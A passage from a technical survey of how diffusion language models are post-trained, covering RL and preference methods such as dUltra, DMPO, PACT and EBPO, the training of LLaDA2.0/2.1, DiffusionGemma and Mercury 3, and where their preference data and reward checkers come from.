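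Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning should leave the unmasking order open. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues cite JustGRPO, a 2026 method whose developers found that generating tokens in any order during training may limit a model's reasoning. Zhang and Sheng's team still keeps flexible orders so that training matches generation.

### dUltra: a learned planner that stopped unmasking

*dUltra* (Chen, Ratliff and colleagues, 2025) trains the unmasking order mainly for speed. It adds a small planner to LLaDA that gives each masked position its own probability of being filled at the current step. The model then samples independently for each position whether to fill it, so the number of tokens filled per step can vary. The exact probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of every decision to fill a position or leave it masked.

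Before reinforcement learning, the planner learns to imitate Fast-dLLM, a rule that fills every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The reward combines answer correctness, the answer's log-probability under an autoregressive teacher model, and a penalty for each decoding step.

Even with exact probabilities, training was unstable under plain GRPO. The planner's unmasking probabilities collapsed to zero, and the number of steps grew out of control. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty for slow paths also discouraged correct decisions. For example, if the model fills only three positions when it could safely have filled five, the path gets a low advantage, and GRPO makes the three correct decisions less likely too.

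This can only be part of the explanation. Penalising a path also lowers the probability of its decisions to leave positions masked, and the two effects cancel on average when a model is trained on its own fresh samples. Sampling noise and the teacher-based reward, which was high for very slow generation, may also have contributed.

The fix was to set all negative advantages to zero, so that the planner learns only from paths with above-average rewards. This kept training stable. In SPG's experiments, ignoring bad answers greatly reduced accuracy on puzzles, so the same fix might hurt accuracy where speed is not the goal.

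| 256-token answers, 32-token blocks | GSM8K | Steps | MATH500 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM | 77.6 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| dParallel | 77.1 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 35.2 |
| d3LLM | 72.5 | 25.8 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| dUltra | 81.3 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 33.2 |

dParallel and d3LLM learn to decode faster by imitating stored paths. dUltra beat both on accuracy, with fewer steps on GSM8K and about as many on MATH500. Compared with Fast-dLLM it needed less than half the steps, and it was more accurate on GSM8K but slightly less so on MATH500.

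### Fitting the optimal model directly

All these methods adjust the probability of an answer or a path according to its reward. Another group trains the network towards the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective that also underlies DPO. In that solution, the optimal model is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reverse the KL divergence in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (DMPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning in effect minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which tends to concentrate the model on one kind of good answer. DMPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalises the model for missing any answer that the optimal model would give. Both objectives have the same solution if the probabilities are exact and the network can represent any distribution.

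Minimising the reversed divergence means maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over answers from the optimal model. Nobody can sample from that model, so DMPO takes answers from the old copy and reweights them. It then replaces the log-likelihood with the ELBO:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,\mathcal B_\theta(o_i\mid x),\qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{r_i}{\beta}+\log\frac{p_{\rm ref}(o_i\mid x;\sigma_i)}{p_{\rm old}(o_i\mid x;\sigma_i)}\right)$$

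Here $\sigma_i$ is a particular unmasking order. The loss is the ordinary pre-training loss with a weight on each answer. DMPO still needs likelihoods along one order to compute the weights, but it doesn't need the gradients of those likelihoods or a probability ratio between the current and old models. Because the weights are positive, training only raises the ELBO. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so raising it raises the minimum value the log-likelihood can take.

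However, when groups are small, positive weights can noticeably reinforce wrong answers. Suppose one answer in four is correct, $\beta=0.5$ and the old copy still equals the reference. The correct answer then has a weight of 0.71 and each wrong one 0.10. Zhu and colleagues found that small batches were a problem and subtract a baseline from the weights. Subtracting the average, for instance, gives 0.46 for the correct answer and −0.15 for each wrong one. The negative weights train the model against wrong answers, but they also bring back the risk of lowering the bound without lowering the likelihood. For large $\beta$, weights centred in this way become proportional to GRPO's advantages, so the two approaches are more similar than their derivations suggest.

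*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual direction of the KL divergence and fits the network's predictions for individual tokens. The method uses the advantage to turn the model's own predictions into those of a slightly better teacher, then trains the model to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. It needs neither the normalising constant $Z(x)$ nor an estimate of an answer's likelihood. Tang and colleagues also show that recent ELBO-based methods measure the distance to such a teacher in different ways. They report more stable training on LLaDA and Dream and accuracy gains of up to 19.6% over those methods.

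LFPO, from *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026), likewise trains the token predictions directly. It samples and scores several answers per prompt, as GRPO does, but its loss contrasts better and worse paths instead of comparing their likelihoods. It processes the answers in batches and frees the memory after each batch.

### PACT: a value for every partial answer

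DMPO weights whole answers, so it cannot tell a decisive step from an irrelevant one. Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, published in October, apply the same optimal solution to single steps. Their method, PACT, rests on a quantity they call the potential of a partial answer:

$$h(\tau_k)=\mathbb E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\tau_k\big],\qquad \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})}=\log h(\tau_k)-\log h(\tau_{k-1})$$

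The average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. By the second equation, the optimal model makes a step more likely exactly in proportion to how much it raises the potential. With PACT's setting of $\beta=0.1$ and a reward of 0 or 1, a step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90% should become 1.8 times as likely.

PACT learns the log-potential with a small added network. Its loss penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on 16 sampled steps per path. A second penalty pulls the log-potential of each partial answer towards the final reward divided by $\beta$. Training needs no whole-answer likelihood or clipping.

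The second penalty changes the target considerably. In the example, it pulls the two log-potentials towards 5 and 9, and a difference of 4 would make the step 55 times as likely, instead of 1.8 times. Singh and Belilovsky acknowledge that this is a biased estimate of the true log-potential. They chose it because estimating the log-potential directly would take many extra completions or produce very noisy targets. PACT also leaves the choice of positions out of the loss, so the theory motivates the method more than it describes what training converges to.

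Experiments support scoring each step separately. TraFL, a related method, applies one such condition to the whole answer, so errors in different steps can cancel out. In Singh and Belilovsky's implementation, TraFL's GSM8K accuracy peaked at 83.4 and then declined, while PACT reached 89.1.

Training the choice of positions did not help PACT. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 87.7 when the choice depended on the model's own confidence and to 88.6 with a separate module. Both drops are small enough to be partly chance, so they do not overturn the consistent gains from mask-aware training. However, those gains may depend on the rest of the objective.

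### Accuracy and compute on LLaDA

Singh and Belilovsky retrained several earlier methods with their public code, giving each the same number of generated answers as PACT. One was AGRPO, which estimates the path gradient from randomly sampled steps. The scores below are for LLaDA 8B Instruct and 256-token answers:

| Method | Trained by | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
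| No further training | | 79.2 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| AGRPO | Singh and Belilovsky | 85.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 83.2 |
| DMPO | Singh and Belilovsky | 85.2 | 38.6 | 76.6 | 42.4 |
| PACT | Singh and Belilovsky | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |
| Mask-aware policy gradients | its developers | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| SPG | its developers | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

PACT has the highest score in every column, and its three-point lead on GSM8K is too large for the choice of test questions to explain. It reached AGRPO's best GSM8K accuracy in 28.6 GPU-hours, compared with 53.4 for AGRPO. The full run took 165 GPU-hours on H100s, about the same as the 160 reported for mask-aware policy gradients on that task. But the two runs differ in learning rate and numerical precision, so PACT's objective may not account for the whole difference.

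Reruns can also understate a method's performance. AGRPO's current paper reports 79.7 on Countdown, nearly twice the 42.2 in the table, and Singh and Belilovsky could not find the reason for the difference. An earlier version of the AGRPO paper reported 40.0.

d2's own results on LLaDA, 85.0 on GSM8K, 41.6 on MATH500, 56.6 on Countdown and 91.9 on Sudoku, do not fit into this ranking. Its Sudoku prompts contained no solved puzzles, while those for all the methods in the table contained three, and LLaDA itself scored only 11.8 in d2's evaluation. The TraDo models started from SDAR and have no counterpart here.

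## How the largest diffusion models were post-trained

Most of the experiments so far used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and measured what one method added to a fixed starting model. Companies that build larger diffusion models describe their post-training (everything after pre-training) in less detail and seldom measure the effect of a single stage.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Training on judged answers | Likelihood estimator |
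|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0 | 16 and 100 billion | autoregressive base models | DPO on 1.5 million pairs | block-wise ELBO, one draw |
| LLaDA2.1 | 16 and 100 billion | extension of LLaDA2.0 | reinforcement learning | block-wise ELBO, several noise levels |
| DiffusionGemma | 25.2 billion | post-trained autoregressive model | reinforcement learning with distillation | unpublished |
| Mercury 3 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |

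### LLaDA2.0: DPO after conversion from a base model

LLaDA2.0, from Ant Group and several universities, has two versions, mini with 16 billion parameters and flash with 100 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Bie and colleagues converted them from the autoregressive base models Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0.

The conversion treats an autoregressive model as a block diffusion model with blocks of one token. Bie and colleagues raised the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, where each training sequence is a single block. After extensive training at that size, they gradually reduced the blocks to a small size such as 32 tokens, which makes caching possible again.

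Bie and colleagues then fine-tuned on instructions, using complementary masks and leaving out the most extreme masking levels. They also added a loss that raises the model's confidence only in tokens it already predicts correctly. A more confident model can fill in more tokens per step, so the added loss raised the speed of LLaDA2.0-flash from 383 to 535 tokens per second.

The last stage was DPO with ELBO estimates. The 1.5 million preference pairs cover general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, among other areas. Bie and colleagues do not say who or what wrote or judged the answers. The reference model was the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ was 0.1.

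Each ELBO estimate used a single draw, whereas VRPO uses eight. The formula as printed also applies the same masking level to every block of the answer, although the choice of level causes most of the noise in such estimates. The small $\beta$ reduces the effect of this noise. If the noise in the combined ELBO differences has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the preference score has a standard deviation of only 1, and the resulting bias in the loss is at most 1/8 by the tighter limit given for VRPO.

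Bie and colleagues publish no scores from before the DPO stage, so its effect is unknown. They describe post-training as a way to align the model with human intent and make it safe, but their 47 benchmarks include no human ratings of answers and no safety tests.

After post-training, LLaDA2.0-flash averaged 73.2, against 72.2 for Ling-flash-2.0, and the mini version averaged 64.3, against 65.8 for its Ling counterpart. The Ling models were presumably the instruction-tuned versions. The gaps on individual benchmarks were much larger, with LLaDA2.0-flash scoring 94.5 on HumanEval against Ling's 86.0, but 62.0 on GPQA against 67.1. These differences reflect both the conversion to diffusion and separate post-training, so they do not measure the effect of diffusion alone.

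### LLaDA2.1: reinforcement learning with a block-wise bound

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the two model sizes but changed how the model decodes. The model can replace a token it has already written if it becomes confident enough in a different one, so it can fill in tokens faster and correct mistakes afterwards. The developers trained it to do this by replacing some tokens in the training texts with random ones and having it restore the originals.

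They then applied reinforcement learning with a method called ELBO-based block-level policy optimization (EBPO). It uses GRPO's clipping with a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$\log\rho(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\log p_\theta(y^b\mid z_n,x)-\log p_{\rm old}(y^b\mid z_n,x)\Big)$$

Here $z_n$ is a noisy copy of the answer, at noise level $t_n$, joined to the complete answer. With the same block attention as in dTRPO, each model needs only one pass per noise level, however long the answer is. The noise levels and their weights $w_n$ play the same role as in GDPO.

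Despite the name, the blocks matter only for computing the ratio. EBPO clips once per answer, not once per block.

The ratio printed for LLaDA2.1 is not divided by the length of the answer. ESPO found such ratios unusable, so LLaDA2.1 probably normalises by length somewhere else, perhaps in the weights.

It is also unclear how editing enters the likelihood. The model may replace several wrong tokens before it reaches its final answer, and the formula has no separate term for these replacements. The training software supports both filling and editing, but Bie and colleagues list integrating editing into reinforcement learning as future work.

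They describe this as the first large-scale reinforcement learning framework designed for diffusion language models. They do not name the reward functions or training prompts, or report a comparison with and without reinforcement learning.

In its more careful decoding mode, LLaDA2.1-flash averaged 73.5 on 33 benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for LLaDA2.0-flash. In its faster mode, it averaged 72.3 but produced 5.9 tokens per forward pass instead of 3.1. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the whole gain in the careful mode. One of the larger increases, from 66.9 to 72.9, was on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Reinforcement learning seldom teaches a model new facts, so the additional pre-training probably contributed.

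### DiffusionGemma: random tokens instead of masks

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 and described its training in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) at the end of July. DiffusionGemma was built from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token. Unlike LLaDA2.0, it started from the final public weights of an already post-trained model. The conversion to diffusion and the later reinforcement learning together used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

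DiffusionGemma uses tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 262,000 as noise, instead of the mask tokens used in masked diffusion. Training might turn "the cat sat" into "the invoice sat" without marking the second word as wrong, so the network has to identify which tokens are wrong and predict their replacements.

The model writes in blocks of 256 tokens, from left to right:

1. It fills a block with random tokens.
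2. It predicts a probability distribution for every position in the block and draws a token from each.
3. It keeps the tokens at the positions where it is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 48 predictions in all, and stops early once its predictions are confident and no longer change.

This takes about 12 steps per block on average. Any token can still change until the block is finished, even one kept at an earlier step.

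Random-token noise affects every likelihood estimator in the earlier sections. LLaDA's ELBO sums predictions at masked positions, and DiffusionGemma has no masked positions. A likelihood bound also exists for random-token noise, in a different form. DiffusionGemma's fine-tuning loss is the plain prediction error over all 256 positions, without LLaDA's $1/t$ weight, rather than this bound.

The one-pass estimate may also vary from one run to the next, because a fully noised answer is a different random text each time, whereas a fully masked answer of a given length is always the same input. DiffusionGemma complicates the estimate further with self-conditioning, which feeds its previous predictions back into the network at each step. Its predictions therefore depend on both the current text and how the model got there.

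### Rewards and distillation in one stage

After fine-tuning, the model wrote good answers when it could take many steps, but when limited to 48 steps it often fell into loops. On one genetics question it reasoned correctly at first, then repeated the digit 1 and never gave an answer.

Google DeepMind addressed both quality and speed in a single stage called sampler distillation and reinforcement learning (SD-RL). The model writes answers using many denoising steps. Training then uses the recorded denoising paths to raise the reward and to teach the model to match the quality of its own slower decoding in fewer steps.

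Confidence links the two goals. If a model gives "red sunset" and "blue moon" equal probability and fills in both words at once, it draws the words independently, so half of its outputs will be "red moon" or "blue sunset". If it puts nearly all its probability on one phrase, these mixtures become rare and a single step is enough. SD-RL makes the model more certain in this way, which also triggers early stopping sooner and so shortens the paths used in later training. The developers found it worthwhile to keep training after the reward levelled off, because the model kept getting faster. The added certainty probably makes its answers less varied.

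SD-RL raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points, increased the number of tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20, and cut the length of answers by about half. These results are the clearest evidence that post-training improved a large diffusion model, but they do not separate the effect of the rewards from that of distillation.

The developers do not name their reward functions. They adapted the data mixture from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning and list helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following among the target abilities. Rules can check much of the math and code, but no simple rule measures helpfulness, so its reward probably came from a trained reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

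It is therefore unknown whether human preferences played a part in DiffusionGemma's post-training. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google trained a reward function for the first Gemma models on pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Those models are several generations older, so their training does not establish what Google used for DiffusionGemma.

The developers also have not published how they handle likelihoods. They cite *d1* among other examples of reward-driven training but give no formula for the SD-RL objective. They record whole denoising paths, so they could have scored each step as TraceRL does, but they could also have avoided likelihoods altogether.

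### What DiffusionGemma kept and lost

The final weights still work in the original Gemma 4 architecture, where they generate text from left to right. This makes it possible to divide the loss in accuracy into two parts. The difference between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode comes from the changed weights. The remaining difference comes from using those weights for diffusion. All scores below are with thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering:

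| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition math) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
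| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

Gemma 4's speed includes a method that drafts several tokens ahead. Without it, Gemma 4 also runs at 204 tokens per second.

Performance on instruction following and easy math hardly dropped. On AIME, most of the 19-point loss appears only with diffusion decoding, although the test has just 30 problems. On Tau2 Retail, 10 of the 14 points are already lost in left-to-right mode. The developers describe the loss in that mode as minor, which is true of most benchmarks in the table but not of Tau2 Retail.

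Shorter answers may explain part of the drop in performance. With thinking mode off, Gemma 4 scores 80.0 on AIME, while DiffusionGemma scores 57.5 when generating left to right and 50.8 with diffusion. Gemma 4's answers in this mode average 1,816 tokens across seven benchmarks, and DiffusionGemma's left-to-right answers average 1,025. The developers list this brevity as a limitation of DiffusionGemma because it rules out the gains that longer reasoning usually brings.

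They also claim that DiffusionGemma substantially outperforms earlier diffusion models with public weights. It does on most of their tests, but LLaDA2.1-flash scored 80.0 on AIME, 11 points higher than DiffusionGemma. In the same evaluation, LLaDA2.1-flash scored only 45.0 on GSM8K, a far easier test on which its predecessor scored 96.1 in its developers' own evaluation. The low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers than from an inability to do grade-school math.

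### Does behaviour arrive with the weights?

Converting a post-trained model can preserve the effects of its preference training without repeating that training. If human judgements shaped Gemma 4's answers, DiffusionGemma may have kept their effects even if its own training used none. LLaDA2.0 started from base models, so it had no earlier preference training to preserve and had to be trained to behave as an assistant after conversion.

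DiffusionGemma can still generate text from left to right, which supports this idea. The published fine-tuning loss contains only the denoising task, so this ability probably came from Gemma 4. The model also kept Gemma 4's image input, long context and thinking mode.

These abilities emerged in the new form at different times. Before fine-tuning, the network could not denoise text at all. Ordinary answers became good after moderate training, but reasoning in thinking mode took much longer and at first often collapsed into repetition. Even the finished model sometimes fails to close its reasoning section when a prompt contains an image. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it scored 54.3 with thinking mode and 66.0 without.

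The published results do not show which behaviours came with the weights and which the later training taught again. The developers do not identify the source of the fine-tuning answers. If Gemma 4 wrote some of them, the diffusion model could have learned Gemma 4's habits from that text. SD-RL then rewarded helpfulness and instruction following directly. Researchers could separate these influences more cleanly by converting both the base and the post-trained version of Gemma 4 with the same data and comparing their behaviour before any reinforcement learning.

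Such a test would also need different benchmarks. IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check, and Google DeepMind's evaluation does not measure which harmful requests the model refuses or whether people prefer its answers to Gemma 4's. A model could keep its IFEval score and still lose much of what preference training had taught it. Fast-dLLM-v2, also converted from an instruction-tuned model, lost ability that later preference training only partly restored.

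### Mercury 3: performance claims without a training recipe

Inception launched Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. In *Diffusion at Scale*, Inception says the model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and generates 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times as fast as those models. Chief executive Stefano Ermon made a slightly weaker claim about quality in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, an interview with Hiner (2026), calling the model "comparable" to the other two.

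Speed depends heavily on hardware and workload. Inception reported about 1,000 tokens per second for the earlier Mercury 2, while Google DeepMind measured about 600 through a public interface.

Inception says that Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury, but does not give the total. In its launch post, the company does not say whether it converted an autoregressive model or trained from scratch, and does not disclose any preference data, reward functions, training objective or likelihood estimator.

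Inception has been a little more open about the previous version. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Ermon writes that customer feedback and failures in real use helped improve the company's tests and focus its training. That could mean anything from choosing new topics to training directly on users' ratings. Hiner also reports that Inception used groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve the model, but the stated result was a 16% increase in speed, not better answers.

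Ermon also co-authored the paper that introduced ESPO, so Inception's leadership knows the published methods well. Inception has not disclosed whether Mercury 3 uses any of them.

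## Which data and reward functions were reused

Research groups disclose more about their preference data than the companies behind the largest models do. Most of the public preference pairs they used had already been used with autoregressive models. In the best-documented cases, the preference labels came from another language model.

### Where the preference pairs came from

| Method or model | Preference data | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Public |
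|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 350,000 internal pairs | unpublished, apart from some better answers by stronger language models | reward models | no |
| ELBO-KTO, SDPO | UltraFeedback | 17 language models | GPT-4 | yes |
| ELBO-KTO | kto-mix-14k | same as in dpo-mix-7k, an earlier set from Argilla | same as in dpo-mix-7k | yes |
| dTRPO | Argilla's math pairs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | yes |
| dTRPO | SmolTalk2 preference set, Vezora's code pairs | not named in the dTRPO paper | not named in the dTRPO paper | yes |
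| LLaDA2.0 | 1.5 million pairs | unpublished | unpublished | no |

For LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues removed low-quality samples and near-duplicates, then used reward models to select the best of the remaining samples. They also replaced some preferred answers with the output of stronger language models. About 35% of the final set is creative writing, 18% general knowledge, 16% language-processing tasks, 14% math and 5% code. The code portion is about 17,500 pairs.

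The replacements affect what the model learns from each pair. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker one wrote the other, the two probably differ in style and length as well as quality. Training can lower the DPO loss through any of these differences, so LLaDA 1.5 may partly have learned the stronger model's style.

UltraFeedback's history is better documented. According to Argilla, which develops software for building such datasets, the dataset's creators gathered about 64,000 prompts from existing collections such as ShareGPT and FLAN. They collected answers to each prompt from four language models and had GPT-4 rate every answer on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Stanford AIMS Lab's statistics page for the dataset, *UltraFeedback*, lists 17 models in total and ratings for 24% of possible model-prompt pairs, which is consistent with four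 answers per prompt. The paper that introduced the dataset, *UltraFeedback*, presents this AI feedback as a scalable alternative to human feedback.

DPO needs a winner and a loser, so the four ratings for each answer have to be reduced to a single preference. One version in Argilla's collection *preference datasets for dpo* does this by comparing the answers' average ratings. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and instruction following but 3 for honesty and truthfulness, while another scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for everything else. The first wins by 4.0 to 3.75, although the second scores higher for honesty and truthfulness. The resulting label doesn't include the small margin or the reasons for it.

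Both judges in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* were OpenAI models, like GPT-4, which rated UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the two judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This makes the result less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, but related models may share a bias. The paper lists human evaluation as future work.

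The other ELBO-KTO dataset, kto-mix-14k, is also used to train autoregressive models. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses it to demonstrate KTO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. ELBO-KTO can use the same prompts, answers and labels, and needs to change only how training scores them.

For dTRPO, Zhang and colleagues followed SmolLM3, an autoregressive model, in relying mainly on the SmolTalk2 preference set, and took many of their training settings from SmolLM3's script. They also added preference pairs for math and code. *RLHF + Code*, by the Hugging Face user mayankagarwal, lists Vezora's code set at 54,000 rows, about a tenth of dTRPO's 500,000 pairs if Zhang and colleagues used all of it. Argilla's *Create a mathematical preference dataset* describes making math pairs by having GPT-3.5 invent problems and write three answers to each.

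Dream's 1.8 million instruction pairs each consist of a prompt and one answer to imitate, so they contain no judgement about which of two answers is better.

### Checkers supply most of the rewards

Preference training is a small part of this field. In a table that runs to August 2026, Ma and colleagues list 30 methods for diffusion language models and place only LLaDA 1.5 and ELBO-KTO under human preference alignment. Nearly all the others target math, code or puzzles, where a program can check the answer. The table omits SDPO, energy matching and dTRPO, but preference methods would still be a small minority if it included them.

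The heading "human preference" also overstates people's role. Reward models ranked the data for LLaDA 1.5, and GPT-4 rated one of the two datasets for ELBO-KTO. People may have influenced these judgements indirectly, through the training of these models.

The methods for math, code and puzzles share a small set of tasks and checks with autoregressive work:

| Task | Examples of data | What the checker does |
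|---|---|---|
| Math | GSM8K, MATH | compares the final answer with the known one |
| Programming | problems with test cases; HumanEval and MBPP for evaluation | runs the program on the tests |
| Countdown | sets of numbers with a target | checks which numbers the expression uses and what it equals |
| Sudoku | 4×4 grids | checks the completed grid |

GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP all date from 2021, several years before LLaDA. Their checkers need only the finished text, so they work the same way for any language model. dUltra uses an autoregressive teacher's log-probability as part of its reward, and Google DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma's data mixture from the one used in Gemma 4's reinforcement learning.

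The same check can measure something different in a diffusion model. LLaDA's answer length is fixed in advance, so a correct derivation that runs out of space gets no reward. In the ESPO experiments, Dream solved nearly all the Sudoku puzzles when it answered directly, but few when the prompt called for reasoning first. A reward for correct grids therefore teaches the model to give a usable answer in the requested format, as well as to solve puzzles.

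Some rewards are new. dUltra penalises every decoding step, which would make little sense for a model that always writes one token at a time. SAPO, from Ma and colleagues, compares the reward at two points on the unmasking path and gives more credit to steps that bring the model closer to a correct answer. Diffusion models suit such intermediate rewards because the network predicts every masked token at each step, so an ordinary checker can score a provisional answer before generation ends.

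Rewards for math and code improved a narrower set of skills than preference pairs did. Zhang and colleagues evaluated SDAR and TraDo, a version of SDAR trained with TraceRL on math and code. TraDo scored 4.5 points higher on MATH and 8.4 higher on LiveCodeBench, but on IFEval it scored 62.9 against SDAR's 63.0, a difference of one prompt. Training with dTRPO on the 500,000 preference pairs raised Fast-dLLM-v2's scores on both IFEval and math. TraDo's narrower gains may come from the choice of tasks rather than from verifiable rewards themselves, because a program can also check the instructions in IFEval.

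### The missing autoregressive control

If a diffusion model improves after training on reused preference pairs, the data were of some use. To judge how well they transferred, we also need to know how much the same data would have improved an autoregressive model.

DiffuCoder includes such a comparison for verifiable rewards, and its diffusion model gained somewhat more than the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder. The puzzle results have no similar control. In Ma and colleagues' table, the best diffusion models had been trained on the puzzles, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested as released. The best diffusion scores are 87.5 on Countdown and 96.2 on Sudoku, compared with 6.2 and 21.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

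There is even less evidence for preference data. An earlier second round of DPO on Notus-7B, an autoregressive model, used Argilla's math pairs. The model improved in STEM subjects and the humanities but got worse at math. Fast-dLLM-v2 gained 4.0 points on MATH with dTRPO, but the math pairs were only part of its training data, so the two results do not show that diffusion models make better use of these pairs than autoregressive models do.

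Zhang and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that was converted into Fast-dLLM-v2, but did not train it on the 500,000 pairs. Measured against those scores, training Fast-dLLM-v2 on the pairs with dTRPO recovered about two thirds of the performance lost in the conversion on GSM8K and MT-Bench, a third on MATH and IFEval, and none on MBPP+.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through preference training and reinforcement learning before its conversion, so in this recovery it may have relearned old behaviour from the new pairs more than it learned anything new.

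The different starting points would also distort a simple comparison of gains. Fast-dLLM-v2 gained 3.4 points on MT-Bench, rising from 3.2 to 6.5. The autoregressive Qwen2.5 starts at 8.1 out of 10, so it could gain at most 1.9. The data would look nearly twice as effective on the diffusion model even if training gave Qwen2.5 a perfect score.

SmolLM3 is not a clean control for dTRPO, although dTRPO borrowed its preference data and much of its recipe. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and, according to AIAL (2025), was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Fast-dLLM-v2 has 7 billion parameters and started from the weights of a model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues also added math and code pairs and updated only some of the layers. Any of these differences could affect how much each model gained.

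Runs on UltraFeedback are hard to compare for similar reasons. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that the dataset's binary labels are common in DPO-style training of autoregressive chatbots. Those chatbots start from different weights, and the reported measures also differ. ELBO-KTO's win rate is against LLaDA itself, so it cannot be compared with an autoregressive model's win rate against GPT-4. A comparable figure would require using the same judge and prompts and comparing each trained model against its own starting version.

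A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one autoregressive model. Researchers would convert one copy to a diffusion model and train the other on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. They would then train both on the same preference pairs, tuning the settings separately because a value of $\beta$ that suits exact likelihoods may not suit noisy estimates. Zhu and colleagues, for example, did no hyperparameter search for LLaDA 1.5 because of limited hardware. The models would still differ somewhat in starting ability, but researchers could reduce this difference by comparing them at similar benchmark scores.

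### Answers written by other models

Most stored preference pairs are off-policy for a diffusion model. TIB, a German research library, describes UltraFeedback as 63,000 pairs sampled from models other than the fine-tuned model that preference training starts from. Autoregressive models have this problem too, but a diffusion model also generates text differently from the models that produced the pairs.

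The data doesn't directly record the order in which the original model wrote an answer. Training masks parts of the finished answer and teaches the network to restore them, regardless of that order. But the order may have affected the content, because an autoregressive model must write its reasoning before its conclusion for the reasoning to help, while a diffusion model can fill in both together.

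Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Dream on worked solutions from autoregressive Qwen2.5 models, and found that masking one block at a time from left to right worked much better than random masking of the whole answer. This could be because the solutions have a left-to-right structure, or because block masking more closely matched the way Dream decoded its answers in the test.

A more general problem is that the model may almost never generate the stored answers. Suppose it gives a stored answer a log-likelihood of −300 and its own typical answer −60. Raising the stored answer's log-likelihood to −295 makes that answer about 150 times as likely, but the model will still practically never generate it. Training on such pairs helps only if the same weight change also improves the answers the model does generate.

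According to the judge, the model trained with ELBO-KTO about matched the dataset's good answers on UltraFeedback and came close to them on kto-mix-14k.

The bad answers were a less obvious match for the model. In kto-mix-14k, they won 47.3% of comparisons with LLaDA's answers, so they were nearly as good as the model's own. Answers in such a dataset are often labeled bad only because another answer to the same prompt was better. Training the model to make them less likely could also have made acceptable answers less likely.

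Zhu and colleagues used LLaDA 8B Instruct itself as the reference model, as did the ELBO-KTO paper. Neither first fine-tuned it further on the preferred answers, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend for such data. Doing so might have brought the model closer to the stored text before DPO or KTO began.

Using stored answers reduces the compute and memory needed for training. ELBO-KTO computed the reference model's likelihood estimates once, before training, so it never had to keep both the reference model and the model being trained in memory. In GRPO, the answers keep changing, so each batch needs new estimates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that generating a new answer takes hundreds of forward passes, whereas dTRPO needs four to score a stored pair.

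### Training on the model's own answers

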